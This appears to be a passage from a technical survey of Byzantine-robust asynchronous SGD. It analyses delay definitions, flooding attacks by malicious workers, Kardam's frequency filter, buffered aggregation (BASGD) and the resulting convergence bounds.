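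In plain asynchronous SGD, τ_max = 0 would be useless as a definition of loyalty because almost every honest worker would count as Byzantine. The server sends each new model only to the worker that has just delivered a gradient, so after the first arrival, a worker can have zero delay only if it delivers twice in a row. The only honest workers that counted as loyal would be those that report unusually often.

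### Heavily delayed workers as a separate class

Yang and Li had rewritten the definition by 2022, and the journal version uses the new wording. A worker is now loyal if it finishes all its tasks without any fault and the server correctly receives every gradient it sends. Otherwise it is Byzantine. This definition does not depend on delay, and a loyal worker's gradient may be computed from any model from w^0 to w^t. Separately, a worker is called heavily delayed at step t if its delay exceeds τ_max.

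With τ_max = 2, worker C is Byzantine under the 2020 definition but loyal and heavily delayed under the later one. Worker D is Byzantine under both. The later definition is closer to ordinary usage, since being slow doesn't make a worker disloyal. But the gradients that count as loyal under the 2020 definition are exactly those whose drift the proofs can bound, so we use "loyal" in that sense here unless we qualify it.

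The journal version calls this setting partially asynchronous, a term from work by Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis, and explains it as a limit on the number of heavily delayed workers at each step. The original assumption was stricter. Tseng, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis require every processor to use information no older than a fixed number of steps and to remain idle no longer than that. They expect this to hold in most practical cases, for example when each processor follows its own clock and the ratio between clock speeds is bounded. In the totally asynchronous model, delays may grow without limit.

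Yang and Li's assumption falls between the two models. It exempts a few workers from the delay limit at each step and sets no limit on how long an individual worker may remain idle. The exemption makes the assumption more plausible for phones and other devices that occasionally drop out, but it reduces the tolerance for attacks.

### One budget for faults and lateness

Let f be the number of Byzantine workers and h the number of honest workers whose gradients arrive too late at a given step. The theorems based on the new wording require

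f + h ≤ r

where r may not exceed the number of arbitrary inputs that the aggregation rule can withstand. The wording of 2020 leads to the same inequality, because its Byzantine class already contained both groups. Calling a slow worker loyal therefore does not make the method any more tolerant of slow workers.

Suppose 60 workers share 30 buffers, two workers to a buffer. The server averages the gradients within each buffer and, once every buffer holds at least one gradient, takes the median of the 30 averages. The median withstands up to 14 arbitrary values, and each worker can spoil only its own buffer. If six workers are Byzantine and five honest gradients arrive too late, up to 11 buffers are spoiled and the guarantee holds. If nine honest gradients arrive too late instead, up to 15 buffers are spoiled and the guarantee fails, even though 54 of the 60 workers are honest.

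The arithmetic is the same for 30 workers with a buffer each, but there is then hardly any delay. The server must receive a new gradient from every worker before each step, so an honest worker's delay can never exceed 1. Workers could be late only if τ_max = 0. Sharing buffers allows long delays because the server can take a step without waiting for the slower worker of a pair.

Counting late workers and attackers together wastes some information. An attacker can send the most damaging vector available, while a straggler sends a real gradient whose drift is still bounded, though by a higher limit. The server can also count late arrivals by recording when it sent out each model, but nobody can count the Byzantine workers directly. With five late arrivals at a step, an operator would know that the median still tolerates up to nine Byzantine workers. Another approach limits the Byzantine share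 of updates rather than of workers, and *Weight for Robustness* (2025) notes that this agrees with the usual count when training is synchronous.

### Workers that send nothing

Under either wording, a worker outside R^t has no status. Suppose a phone receives the model at step 3 and then goes offline. At step 10 it is neither loyal nor Byzantine, and it is not heavily delayed either, because its delay has no value until a gradient arrives. If it returns at step 500 with a gradient computed on w^3, its delay is 497, and it counts against the budget only at that step.

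Slow workers therefore threaten the guarantee less than their number suggests. In the example, nine slow workers break it only if their gradients all arrive during the same step. If the gradients arrive during nine different steps, no step has more than one slow worker in addition to the six Byzantine workers, for a total of seven.

But silent workers cause two problems that the count does not capture. Their data do not contribute to the model, and if both workers of a buffer are silent, the server cannot make a step at all. Yang and Li address the second problem with a timer. When too many seconds pass without a step, the server empties the buffers and spreads the workers that have responded across them.

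In some models of partial asynchrony, a faulty node can be identified by its silence. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (2012) considers nodes that try to agree on a value although some are faulty. Each node must update its state within a fixed number of iterations, which all nodes know in advance. If a node receives nothing new from a neighbour for that long, it can conclude that the neighbour is faulty. This inference is sound because the model rules out such long silences among honest nodes. In federated learning, the owner of an honest phone may switch it off for a week, so a server that applied this rule would misclassify honest devices as faulty.

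### A limit that the server does not check

τ_max determines which workers count as loyal, but Yang and Li's algorithm never uses it. The server needs a learning rate, a number of buffers, an aggregation function and a timer interval. It places every arriving gradient in a buffer regardless of delay, so it treats C's gradient of 7.29 the same way as A's 3.49. The timer does not enforce τ_max either, because it limits how long the server waits, not how old a gradient may be.

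In their experiments, the two authors slowed each worker by a multiple of its computing time, drawn from a normal distribution restricted to values of zero or more, which has no upper limit. The server treated all gradients alike. Good accuracy in these tests therefore supports the buffering method but does not confirm any particular value of τ_max.

Otsuka and colleagues describe the approach as assuming a known maximum delay, τ_max, for most workers. Whether an engineer has to know this delay depends on the theorem. In the early version, the learning rate η is 1/(L√T), where T is the number of steps, and τ_max appears only in the error bound. One of the theorems in the journal version also requires the product η · L · τ_max to stay below a certain value. If τ_max doubles, the largest permitted learning rate halves, so anyone who follows this theorem has to fix a maximum delay before training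 starts.

A server could enforce the limit by discarding every gradient that arrives too late. The discarded gradients would no longer affect the median, so the whole budget would be available for Byzantine workers. In the example with six Byzantine and nine late workers, the guarantee would hold again. However, a worker that always needs more than τ_max steps would never contribute, and its buffer would have to wait for the other worker. If slow devices hold unusual data, the model would not learn from those data. To enforce the limit, the server also needs to be able to trust the delay it uses for each gradient.

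### Who measures the delay

The server can measure the delay itself. It sends back the current model after every gradient it receives, so it only has to record the step at which it last did this for each worker. Otsuka and colleagues define delay this way, from the worker's previous return to the present one. The workers in Yang and Li's algorithm send no step number with their gradients, so the server would also have to rely on its own records there.

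Other designs rely on information that the sender declares, such as the round numbers in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*. A Byzantine node can attach the expected round number to any vector. If a parameter server filtered gradients by declared delay, it would reject only honest workers, because an attacker would declare a delay of zero while an honest straggler would truthfully declare a delay above the limit.

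The server's own records prevent this lie, but they show only when a model went out and when an answer came back, not which model the worker used. An attacker can keep a gradient computed on w^3, wait until it receives w^10, and send the old gradient at once, so that the recorded delay is zero. Both wordings of the definition make this worker Byzantine, because it has not sent a gradient computed on the model it received, but the server cannot detect this. An attacker can also lengthen the recorded delays of honest workers by sending gradients more often.

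Even an accurate record of delays can be misleading when workers use momentum, as in the second method of the journal version. The recorded delay then applies only to the newest gradient in a worker's running average, and that gradient has a weight of one tenth if β = 0.9. A worker that always returns after two steps stays within a maximum delay of 2, but the gradients in its average come from models that are 2, 4, 6 and more steps old, with a weighted average age of 20 steps.

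### Choosing the maximum delay

If τ_max is too small, honest workers count as late and use up the budget. If it is too large, nearly every honest worker is loyal, but the guarantee has to allow for much more drift. The theorem in the early version contains both effects. It bounds the average squared length of the gradient over the whole training, and part of the bound does not disappear however long training continues. One term in this part is proportional to

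C^(3/2) · τ_max

where C is a constant that grows with r. For 30 buffers and the median, the paper's formula gives a C of about 4.1 for r = 6, 4.7 for r = 11 and 16 for r = 14.

In the earlier example of 60 workers, six of them Byzantine, suppose that no honest gradient is more than 20 steps late. At most five honest gradients per step have a delay above 5, at most eight have a delay above 4, and at most nine have a delay above 3.

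| τ_max | Late honest gradients per step | r | C | C^(3/2) · τ_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6 | 4.1 | 168 |
| 5 | 5 | 11 | 4.7 | 50 |
| 4 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 9 | 15 | none | no guarantee |

The best maximum delay here is 5 steps. Treating the five slowest gradients as Byzantine allows this much lower limit and does little harm, because the median can still tolerate more. Lowering the limit to 4 uses up the remaining tolerance and makes the bound five times as large, and at 3 the theorem no longer applies.

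These figures compare one term of an upper bound and do not predict the error of a real model. With the learning rate of the early theorem, training would proceed identically in all four cases because the server never uses τ_max. The choice of τ_max affects only what one can prove about training. An operator who knows the usual pattern of delays can therefore try several values and keep the best bound, but has to guess the number of Byzantine workers.

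When the learning rate depends on τ_max, setting τ_max too high also slows training. At least in the available proofs, a generous limit slows training more with Byzantine workers than without them. For the momentum method, with workers whose data follow the same distribution, Yang and Li obtain an error term of order τ_max/√T after T steps, which they compare with a term of order τ_max/T for undefended asynchronous SGD. If τ_max doubles, the undefended method needs twice as many steps to keep its term the same size, and the momentum method needs four times as many. Yang and Li consider a looser bound reasonable because the bias from stale gradients lets attackers do more harm, but they do not know whether the dependence on τ_max can be improved.

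A maximum delay that suits one method may be far too large or too small for another, even on the same machines. In plain asynchronous SGD with 60 workers, the average delay is 59 steps. If the server uses 30 buffers, it needs at least 30 gradients for each step, so the average delay is below two steps. A maximum delay of 5 steps would exclude only stragglers from the buffered method, but it would exclude most honest gradients from plain asynchronous SGD whenever the workers run at similar speeds.

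## Why robustness needs a limit on delays or on repeated gradients

A maximum delay is hard to guarantee when phones and other devices can drop out for days, so it would be convenient to train without one. The flooding theorem of Damaskinos and colleagues shows that training without a maximum delay requires some other restriction.

Otsuka and colleagues simulate flooding with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and multiply the Byzantine workers' sending rates by a factor ρ. The Byzantine workers then send a fraction ρ/(2 + ρ) of all gradients, which is one third at ρ = 1, 60% at ρ = 3 and 94% at ρ = 30.

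### The theorem and its proof

Damaskinos and colleagues call a scheme Byzantine-resilient if the true gradient ∇F(w^t) converges to zero with probability 1 despite up to f Byzantine workers, for every loss that meets their assumptions. They prove in Theorem 2 that any distributed SGD scheme that limits neither the delay nor the number of successive gradients it accepts from one worker is not Byzantine-resilient, even for f = 1.

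For the proof, let one worker be Byzantine and faster than all the others. If there is no maximum delay, the honest workers may send nothing for as long as the attacker likes. If there is also no limit on successive gradients from one worker, the server meanwhile applies everything the attacker sends, so the attacker alone determines how the model changes.

Take the loss w²/2 again, with the model at w = 10 and an attacker that always sends −1. Damaskinos and colleagues let the learning rate fall during training, but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite. The rate 1/t is an example. After T steps the model stands at

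10 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T

which is about 17.5 after 1,000 steps and grows without limit. The true gradient equals w, so it grows as well. The attack therefore also defeats schemes with a more modest aim, such as keeping the gradient below some fixed value.

The published proof considers only a run in which no honest gradient ever arrives. The attack also works when delays are finite but have no maximum, so that every honest gradient eventually arrives. Each time an honest gradient has moved the model, the attacker sends enough gradients to undo the step and go further. A finite number is enough because the remaining learning rates always sum to infinity, and the next honest gradient can be late enough to leave time for them.

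Inspecting the content of gradients does not help a server that has no data of its own. The attacker can send correct gradients of a different loss, say (w − 20)²/2. As long as no other worker reports, the server receives what an honest worker would send if that were the real loss. If it would accept these gradients from the honest worker, it also accepts them from the attacker, and the model moves toward 20 instead of 0.

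If the server had its own data, however, it could tell the two losses apart. The theorem is worded for any SGD scheme, but its proof assumes that the server cannot check a gradient independently. The proof therefore does not apply to *Zeno++*, by Xie and colleagues, which uses such a check. Yang and Li include the assumption when they draw a similar conclusion in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*. They consider it necessary to limit how often the server updates the model "when server has no instances", meaning no training examples.

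### Meeting the condition is not enough

The theorem gives a necessary condition. A scheme that limits delays or successive gradients escapes the proof, but may still fail for other reasons.

If the server never accepts two gradients in a row from the same worker, two Byzantine workers can still take turns and shut out everyone else. Even one Byzantine worker can outweigh the honest workers if it supplies every second gradient. For example, at w = 10 and a learning rate of 0.1, an honest gradient of 10 lowers w by 1 and a Byzantine gradient of −20 raises it by 2, so w rises by 1 over the two steps.

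A limit on delays alone lets the attacker send an even larger share of the gradients. If each of four honest workers returns its gradient after exactly 20 server steps, the server receives four honest gradients in every 21, and a fifth worker can supply the other 17. The theorem's two conditions also overlap. If every gradient causes a step and even one honest worker has a maximum delay of 20, no other worker can send more than 20 gradients in a row. But a limit on gradients in a row does not limit delays, because two workers can alternate indefinitely while a third returns nothing.

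Synchronous averaging satisfies both limits in their strictest form, with zero delay and one gradient per worker per round. Blanchard and colleagues showed that a single Byzantine worker can still force any result, so the server also needs a robust way to combine or check gradients.

There are also ways to avoid the attack without a fixed limit on delays or repeated gradients. *Weight for Robustness* assumes that fewer than half of all updates are Byzantine, which rules out the flood in the proof. A server can also give repeated gradients rapidly shrinking weights, as Otsuka and colleagues do, so that even an endless series has a limited effect.

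### A second argument from the impossibility of consensus

Damaskinos and colleagues add a second, two-sentence argument. If Byzantine-resilient SGD were possible under asynchrony without a limit on successive gradients, one could use it to solve asynchronous Byzantine consensus, which is known to be impossible. In the consensus problem, each process starts with a value, say 0 or 1, and all correctly working processes must settle on the same one.

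The impossibility result comes from Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985). They proved that no deterministic asynchronous protocol can guarantee a decision if even one process may stop without warning. The fault is much milder than a Byzantine one, and the network in their model delivers every message exactly once. The proof has three steps:

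1. Some starting position is undecided, in the sense that both outcomes are still possible. Otherwise there would be two starting positions that differ in a single process's value and lead to different outcomes. If that process stays silent, the others cannot know which position they are in, yet would have to decide differently.
2. From any undecided position, the network can deliver any waiting message, if necessary after some others, in such a way that the position remains undecided.
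3. Repeating the second step gives an endless run in which every message arrives and nobody decides.

This result probably does not support Theorem 2, because the argument lacks a construction that turns an SGD scheme into a consensus protocol. SGD produces models that come ever closer to a minimum, whereas a process in a consensus protocol must eventually make a decision it can never change.

The parameter server is a bigger obstacle. Damaskinos and colleagues assume that it is reliable, and a reliable central machine makes consensus easy because it can send everyone the first value it receives. This solves the weak form of consensus that Fischer and colleagues use, in which 0 and 1 merely both have to be possible outcomes. Their theorem applies when any of the processes may fail. A footnote in the Kardam paper mentions replication as a way to make the server reliable, but the replicas must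 then reach consensus among themselves. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presents such a replication method and states that it needs a timing assumption to keep making progress because of the 1985 theorem by Fischer and colleagues.

Randomness weakens the argument further. Fischer and colleagues prove their theorem for deterministic processes and suggest that a less demanding goal, termination with probability 1, may be achievable. SGD draws its examples at random, and the definition of Byzantine resilience requires convergence only with probability 1. The theorem therefore presumably does not exclude a consensus protocol built from SGD.

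Finally, the argument would also rule out Kardam. The endless run constructed by Fischer and colleagues serves the processes from a queue, so each of them gets a turn again and again. Consensus is thus impossible even when no process dominates the others. If resilient SGD implied consensus, Kardam's limit on successive gradients would not help. A valid reduction would have to stop applying once the server imposes that limit, and Damaskinos and colleagues do not explain why it should. Theorem 2 rests on the first proof, which doesn't need the comparison with consensus.

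### The server cannot wait for everyone

Fischer and colleagues point out that in an asynchronous system, one process cannot tell whether another has died or is just very slow. This idea from the consensus literature still applies to training with a reliable server, so a server that collects gradients before each step has to decide how many to wait for.

As explained earlier, it can count on only m − f gradients, f of which may be Byzantine, so an honest majority requires

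m − 2f > f, or m > 3f

Castro and Liskov use this argument to explain why their system needs at least 3f + 1 replicas. With 25 workers, the server can tolerate eight Byzantine ones because it waits for 17 gradients, of which at least nine are honest. With nine Byzantine workers, it can wait for only 16 gradients, and as few as seven may be honest.

A trusted bound on delay changes the calculation. If the server knows that every honest gradient arrives within ten seconds, it can wait ten seconds and treat any worker still missing as faulty. All m − f honest gradients are then in the set, and the condition for an honest majority is

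m − f > f, or m > 2f

With a deadline, the server can tolerate 12 Byzantine workers out of 25 instead of eight. Staying silent no longer helps the attackers, because it only reduces the number of Byzantine gradients in the set. The server also uses more of the honest gradients. With eight Byzantine workers and no deadline, it might ignore eight of the 17 honest gradients at every step, possibly from the same eight workers each time.

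The bound has to hold even under attack. Castro and Liskov warn that an attacker may slow down honest machines, or the connections between them, until the system classifies them as faulty and excludes them. They add that this is generally easier than taking control of a machine. If h honest gradients miss the deadline, the condition becomes

m > 2f + h

and when the attackers can delay as many honest workers as they control, h equals f and the requirement is m > 3f again.

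A limit of one third can arise even without slow or silent machines. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, study workers that communicate synchronously without a central server, where a Byzantine worker can send different values to different neighbours. Their methods also break down at one third when every worker is connected to every other.

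### Partial synchrony as a source of bounds

*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) introduced the standard way to make a limited assumption about delays. A synchronous system has known upper limits on how long a message takes and on how much faster one processor can run than another. An asynchronous system has neither limit. The paper defines two forms of partial synchrony, which lies between these. In one, the limits exist but nobody knows them in advance. In the other, the limits are known but hold only from some unknown moment onwards, for example once a network has recovered from a disturbance.

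Their results for consensus show how much the timing assumption matters. The table gives the smallest number of processors for which some protocol tolerates f faults:

| Type of fault | Synchronous | Partially synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor stops for good | f | 2f + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, with signed messages | f | 3f + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | impossible |

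An entry of f means that a protocol exists no matter how many processors fail. Signatures therefore help greatly in a synchronous system, but they do not increase the number of tolerable faults in a partially synchronous one. These figures apply to processors that must agree without a reliable central node, so they do not directly limit a parameter server.

Dwork and colleagues also consider the shortcut of choosing a limit and calling every processor that exceeds it faulty. They reject it because a limit that is too small could soon make all the processors count as faulty. The 2020 definition of a loyal worker takes this shortcut, and its theorem avoids the problem only because it also assumes that few workers exceed the limit in any one step.

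A server that collects full sets of gradients could handle an unknown delay limit by starting with a short deadline and doubling it whenever too many workers miss it. Once the deadline exceeds the true limit, no honest worker is late. But the server cannot tell when this has happened, because Byzantine workers can stay silent and make it double the deadline again.

### Kardam's frequency filter

Damaskinos and colleagues wanted to allow arbitrary delays, so by their own theorem they had to limit repeated gradients. Kardam does this with a frequency filter, which examines only gradients that have already passed a test of how quickly a worker's gradients change. The server keeps a list of the workers that supplied the last 2f accepted gradients. When worker q delivers a new one, the filter works as follows:

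1. Add q to the end of the list, which now has 2f + 1 entries.
2. Find the f workers that appear most often in it, and add up their entries.
3. Accept the gradient if the total is at most f, and reject it otherwise.

By Lemma 1 of the paper, at least f + 1 of any 2f + 1 gradients accepted in succession come from honest workers. The filter prevents any group of f workers from contributing more than f of these gradients. There are at most f Byzantine workers, so at least f + 1 of the gradients must be from honest ones. The lemma also implies that any f + 1 successive updates include at least one honest gradient, and the convergence proof relies on this.

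The rule is much stricter than it looks. The stated goal is to allow at most f successive gradients from one worker, but the filter in fact requires all 2f + 1 entries to come from different workers. Suppose that one worker appears twice. If the list contains at least f different workers, take this one and any f − 1 of the others. Together they have at least

2 + (f − 1) = f + 1

entries, which is one too many. If the list contains fewer than f different workers, these few account for all 2f + 1 entries, which again exceeds f. A repeat is therefore never acceptable. Conversely, if all entries differ, any f workers have at most f entries and the filter accepts the gradient.

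With f = 2, the list A, B, C, D, A fails because A and B together have three entries. After the server accepts a worker's gradient, that worker has to wait until the server has accepted 2f gradients from other workers, so only m − 2f workers are eligible at any moment.

This creates a problem when Byzantine workers send nothing. The list needs 2f + 1 different names, but only the m − f honest workers can supply them. Training can continue only if

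m − f ≥ 2f + 1, or m > 3f

This is the condition for an honest majority among m − f replies, although Kardam's server never collects a set of replies. If m is exactly 3f + 1 and all f Byzantine workers are silent, only one of the 2f + 1 honest workers is eligible at a time, so they have to report in a fixed, repeating order.

Kardam's convergence theorem requires one more worker, m > 3f + 1, which leaves a choice between two workers at each step in this situation. The main experiments used ten workers with f = 3, one worker too few to meet this condition. In one experiment, three workers multiplied their gradients by −10 and Kardam rejected every false gradient, so under the published rule the seven honest workers would have had to take turns in a fixed order.

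Fixed turns remove most of the benefit of asynchrony. In an example with four workers and f = 1, the Byzantine worker is silent, two honest workers need one second per gradient, and the third needs ten. Plain asynchronous training would use 21 gradients in ten seconds. With the frequency filter, each fast worker can contribute once before both have to wait for the slow one, so the server accepts three gradients in that time and rejects the other 18. A synchronous server that ignored the silent worker would also use three. In a footnote, Damaskinos and colleagues leave open to what extent the filter is too harsh for asynchronous training and note that it can lead to "a randomly shuffled round-robin schedule".

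When more workers are eligible, the server does not have to wait for the slowest. With five active workers and f = 1, four can rotate among themselves forever, so the filter puts no limit on the fifth worker's delay, as Damaskinos and colleagues intended. Xie and colleagues nevertheless list bounded staleness and the limit on successive gradients together as an assumption of Kardam, which they consider very difficult to satisfy in practice. Their objection is fair for the limit on successive gradients, which also excludes fast honest workers, but not for bounded staleness, because Damaskinos and colleagues explicitly allow unbounded delays.

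The lemma counts gradients but does not limit their size. If two honest workers each send a gradient of 1 and a Byzantine worker sends −20, two thirds of the gradients are honest, but their sum is −18. The filter therefore offers no protection without Kardam's other test. The filter also depends on reliable identities. If a Byzantine worker reports under an honest worker's name, it uses up that worker's turn, and the server rejects the real gradient when it arrives.

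### When the attacker moves the clock

Limiting delays instead of repeated gradients would let a fast honest worker contribute any number of gradients. But an attacker can lengthen honest workers' delays by sending more gradients, so a limit on delays may not be less restrictive for honest workers overall.

Suppose four honest workers each need one second per gradient, and a Byzantine worker sends 100 gradients per second. Between two gradients from the same honest worker, the server takes 100 steps with the attacker's gradients and three with those of the other honest workers, so the delay is 103. If the maximum delay is 50, all four honest workers count as Byzantine under the 2020 definition. Without the attacker, each would have a delay of 3 while working at the same speed.

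A theorem based on this definition remains true but no longer applies, because it assumes a limited number of Byzantine workers and all five now count as Byzantine. The definition was supposed to separate acceptable workers from dangerous ones, but here a single dangerous worker determines which workers count as acceptable. The attacker could even send correct gradients at this rate and be the only one of the five that counts as loyal.

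Otsuka and colleagues make this criticism of earlier theory. In their view, assuming a known maximum delay for most workers avoids the main difficulty, which is that a flooding attack can make delays arbitrarily long. An engineer may have good reason to believe that honest workers answer within a certain time, but this is not yet a bound in steps. If an honest worker always answers within D seconds and the server makes at most R steps per second, then

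τ ≤ D · R

Partial synchrony can justify a value for D. But in plain asynchronous training, the attacker controls R, so D alone does not limit the delay.

The server can reject gradients to limit how often an attacker advances its clock. Kardam's frequency filter has this effect, because a rejected gradient does not cause a step and at most f of any 2f + 1 consecutive accepted gradients are Byzantine. In the example with five workers and f = 1, the attacker gets at most one step for every two honest ones. Between two gradients from the same honest worker, the other honest workers then cause three steps and the attacker at most two, so the delay is at most 5 instead of 103.

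Yang and Li's buffers have the same effect. If the 100 gradients all go into the attacker's buffer while another buffer is still empty, the server takes no step, and no honest worker's delay increases.

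## Collecting gradients in buffers before aggregating

Buffers slow a flooding attacker down, and they also give the server several gradients at once, so it can use the median or the trimmed mean again. Yang and Li built a complete training method on this idea, buffered asynchronous SGD (BASGD), and later added a version with momentum (BASGDm). They describe BASGD as the first asynchronous method to withstand malicious workers without any training data on the server, provided the attackers do not know the other workers' gradients. (FedBuff, a method of 2022, also collects updates in a buffer, but mainly to protect privacy.)

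### From an arriving gradient to a server step

The server keeps B buffers, where B is at most m, and assigns each worker to one of them. Yang and Li illustrate this with 15 workers, numbered 0 to 14, and five buffers. Worker s belongs to buffer s mod 5, the remainder when s is divided by 5, so workers 0, 5 and 10 share buffer 0. When worker s delivers a gradient g, the server does the following:

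1. Add g to the average h in the worker's buffer. If g is the N-th gradient there since the last step, the new average is ((N − 1) · h + g) / N.
2. If every buffer now holds at least one gradient, apply a robust rule to the B averages, make one step with the result, and empty all the buffers.
3. Send the current model back to worker s, whether or not there was a step.

Suppose the true gradient is about 1, and seven gradients arrive in this order:

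| Worker | Gradient | Buffer | Average in that buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 8 | −20 | 3 | −5.93 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 14 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 |

The last gradient goes into the only empty buffer, so the server can take a step. The median of the five buffer averages is 0.9, while their mean is −0.43 and would move the model uphill. The Byzantine worker, worker 8, has ruined two good gradients from worker 3, which shares its buffer. But it cannot affect the other four buffers, however many gradients it sends.

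The workers run exactly as in plain asynchronous SGD, without ever waiting. After worker 3 sent its first gradient, the server returned the current model even though it had not made a step, and worker 3 computed its second gradient on that model with a new example. Only the server waits, taking each step once every buffer has a gradient, which is why Yang and Li call the method semi-asynchronous.

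### Fewer steps and shorter delays

Suppose 30 equally fast workers deliver their gradients in a fixed order. In plain asynchronous SGD every gradient has a delay of 29. With B buffers the server makes one step for every B gradients:

| Buffers | Gradients per step | Delay | Ruined buffers the median tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 29 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 or 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 or 3 | 4 |
| 15 | 15 | 1 or 2 | 7 |
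| 30 | 30 | 0 or 1 | 14 |

With 30 buffers, the worker whose gradient completes the set receives the new model, so its next gradient has a delay of 0. The other 29 workers received the previous model, so their next gradients have a delay of 1. The average delay in the table is 29/B. When workers differ in speed, the average delay is m − 1 divided by the average number of gradients per step.

Buffering does not change the age of the gradients in seconds. The model drifts less while a worker computes because the server takes fewer steps in that time, but for the same reason the model learns less from each gradient. Averaging makes each step less noisy, so an engineer can raise the learning rate to compensate, but this brings back some of the drift.

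Differences in worker speed matter most when each worker has its own buffer. The slowest worker then determines how often aggregation can happen, and the extra gradients from faster workers only make the averages in their own buffers more precise.

Increasing the number of buffers, B, lets the system tolerate more attackers but slows training. Robustness depends on the share of buffers that Byzantine workers can ruin, which can exceed their share of the workers. Three Byzantine workers among 30 are only 10%, but they can ruin three of ten buffers, or 30%. The median needs at least seven buffers to withstand them. Yang and Li advise choosing the largest share of attackers that the system has to tolerate and then setting B accordingly. The early version of their work, *BASGD* (Yang and Li, 2020), recommended using as few buffers as possible.

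### When a buffer stays empty

If workers 0, 5 and 10 all go offline in the example with 15 workers, buffer 0 stays empty until the timer runs out and the server reassigns the active workers. The March 2020 version had no timer. In the journal version, the timer runs for Δ seconds and restarts after every step. To reassign workers, the server only has to change a table, and the workers don't need to know about it.

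Δ must not be too short, because each reassignment throws away the gradients collected so far. It must also be long enough for more than B workers to respond, or there won't be a responding worker for every buffer. Yang and Li tested five values of Δ with ten buffers, three Byzantine workers and three stragglers that took ten times as long as the others. With Δ = 0.01 seconds the server rarely took a step, and with 100 seconds it reacted too late to an empty buffer. Between 0.1 and 10 seconds, BASGDm performed steadily and learned faster than both synchronous SGD with momentum and Kardam.

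### Two conditions for the aggregation rule

The first condition is easy to check. A rule is q-Byzantine robust, for a whole number q between 0 and B/2, if it has two properties:

- Adding the same vector to all B inputs adds that vector to the output.
- In every coordinate, the output lies within the range of any B − q of the inputs.

The second property holds for any selection of B − q inputs, so if at most q buffers are ruined, it also holds for a selection with no ruined buffers. For the example averages −5.93, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, a rule with q = 1 has to return a value between 0.8 and 1.0, and a rule with q = 2 has to return 0.9. The trimmed mean has this property if it removes q values from each end. The median has it for the largest possible q, which is (B − 1)/2 rounded down, while the mean doesn't have it for any q.

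The second condition is the one, mentioned earlier, that carries synchronous results over to positive delays. Let G_syn be the output of the rule when no gradient has any delay. The rule is effective, up to a share δ_max of Byzantine workers, if there are constants A₁ and A₂ such that for every model w

E[∇F(w) · G_syn] ≥ ‖∇F(w)‖² − A₁

E‖G_syn‖² ≤ A₂²

The first inequality means that the output points downhill on average unless the squared length of the true gradient is already below A₁. The second limits the length of a step.

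An effective rule must also be stable, which makes the step to positive delays possible. Stability means that if the B inputs change, the output changes by no more than

√(‖change in h_1‖² + … + ‖change in h_B‖²)

The median and the trimmed mean are stable. Yang and Li also name Krum among the rules that satisfy the two inequalities, but Krum is not stable, so the theorems for effective rules do not cover it. Krum selects one of its inputs, and a tiny change can make it select a different one. With one assumed attacker, it selects 3 from the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3.9, but 1 from the values 0.1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The inputs change by 0.14, as the definition measures it, and the output changes by 2.

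### What remains after long training

The journal version's theorems bound the average of E‖∇F(w^t)‖² over T steps. In most of them, r is again the maximum combined number of Byzantine and heavily delayed workers. The true gradient has norm at most D and smoothness constant L, and the noise in an honest gradient has variance at most σ². The constant κ limits how far the average gradient on one worker's data may differ from the true gradient, and it is zero when all workers' data follow the same distribution.

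Theorem 11 covers BASGD with a rule that is r-Byzantine robust and a learning rate of order 1/(L√T). The part of the error that depends on the starting point falls like 1/√T. Three other terms do not shrink with T:

(B − r) · d · D · σ

(B − r) · d · D · κ

(B − r)^(3/2) · d^(3/2) · L · D · D′ · τ_max

Here d is the number of parameters, and D′ is a constant somewhat larger than D that approaches D as the buffers hold more gradients. The first term comes from the robust rule, the second from differences between the workers' data, and the third from delays.

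The delay term should also shrink. To bound the distance between an old model and the current one, the proof adds up the vectors that the server applied in between, but it omits the learning rate η that multiplies each of them. The bound is still valid if η is at most 1, but it is much too loose. Including η reduces the term to the order of τ_max/√T. The same correction applies to the term C^(3/2) · τ_max in the 2020 theorem. It scales that term by the same factor for every τ_max, so it doesn't affect which maximum delay gives the smallest value.

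The other two terms remain and grow with the size of the model. For the classifier with 66,230 parameters mentioned earlier, ten buffers and r = 3, the product (B − r) · d is about 460,000. The first term then exceeds D² unless σ is less than 1/460,000 of D. But the theorem already assumes that the squared length of the gradient is at most D², so it adds almost no information for a network of this size.

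Theorem 12 uses an effective rule instead and gives a more informative bound. Its proof compares the server's actual step with the one it would have made if every honest gradient in the clean buffers had been fresh, while the ruined buffers stayed the same. By the drift bound, each clean buffer differs by an amount proportional to η · L · τ_max. Stability then limits the difference between the two steps to the order of

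√(B − r) · η · L · τ_max · A₂

With η of order 1/√(LT), the resulting delay term is of order

√(L · (B − r)) · τ_max · D · A₂ / √T

It vanishes as training continues, and only the constant A₁ remains, the error that the same rule would leave in synchronous training. Yang and Li show that A₁ is below D² whenever the rule's average error is smaller than D, so the bound is not empty. The price is a condition on the learning rate,

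2 · η² · L² · τ_max² · (B − r) < 1

With ten buffers and r = 3, the product η · L · τ_max has to stay below about 0.27. If the maximum delay τ_max is 5, η · L can be at most 0.053.

### Momentum removes the constant error

In BASGDm the server works exactly as before, but the workers use momentum, with μ in place of the earlier β. Theorem 15 applies when all workers' data follow the same distribution, the rule is (δ, c)-robust and η is at most 1/L. Let K = 4cδ + 1, where δ is now the share of Byzantine and heavily delayed workers together. For μ close to 1, the two largest terms besides the starting error are about

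2K · (1 − μ)² · σ²

16K² · η² · L² · (τ_max + 1)² · D² / (1 − μ)²

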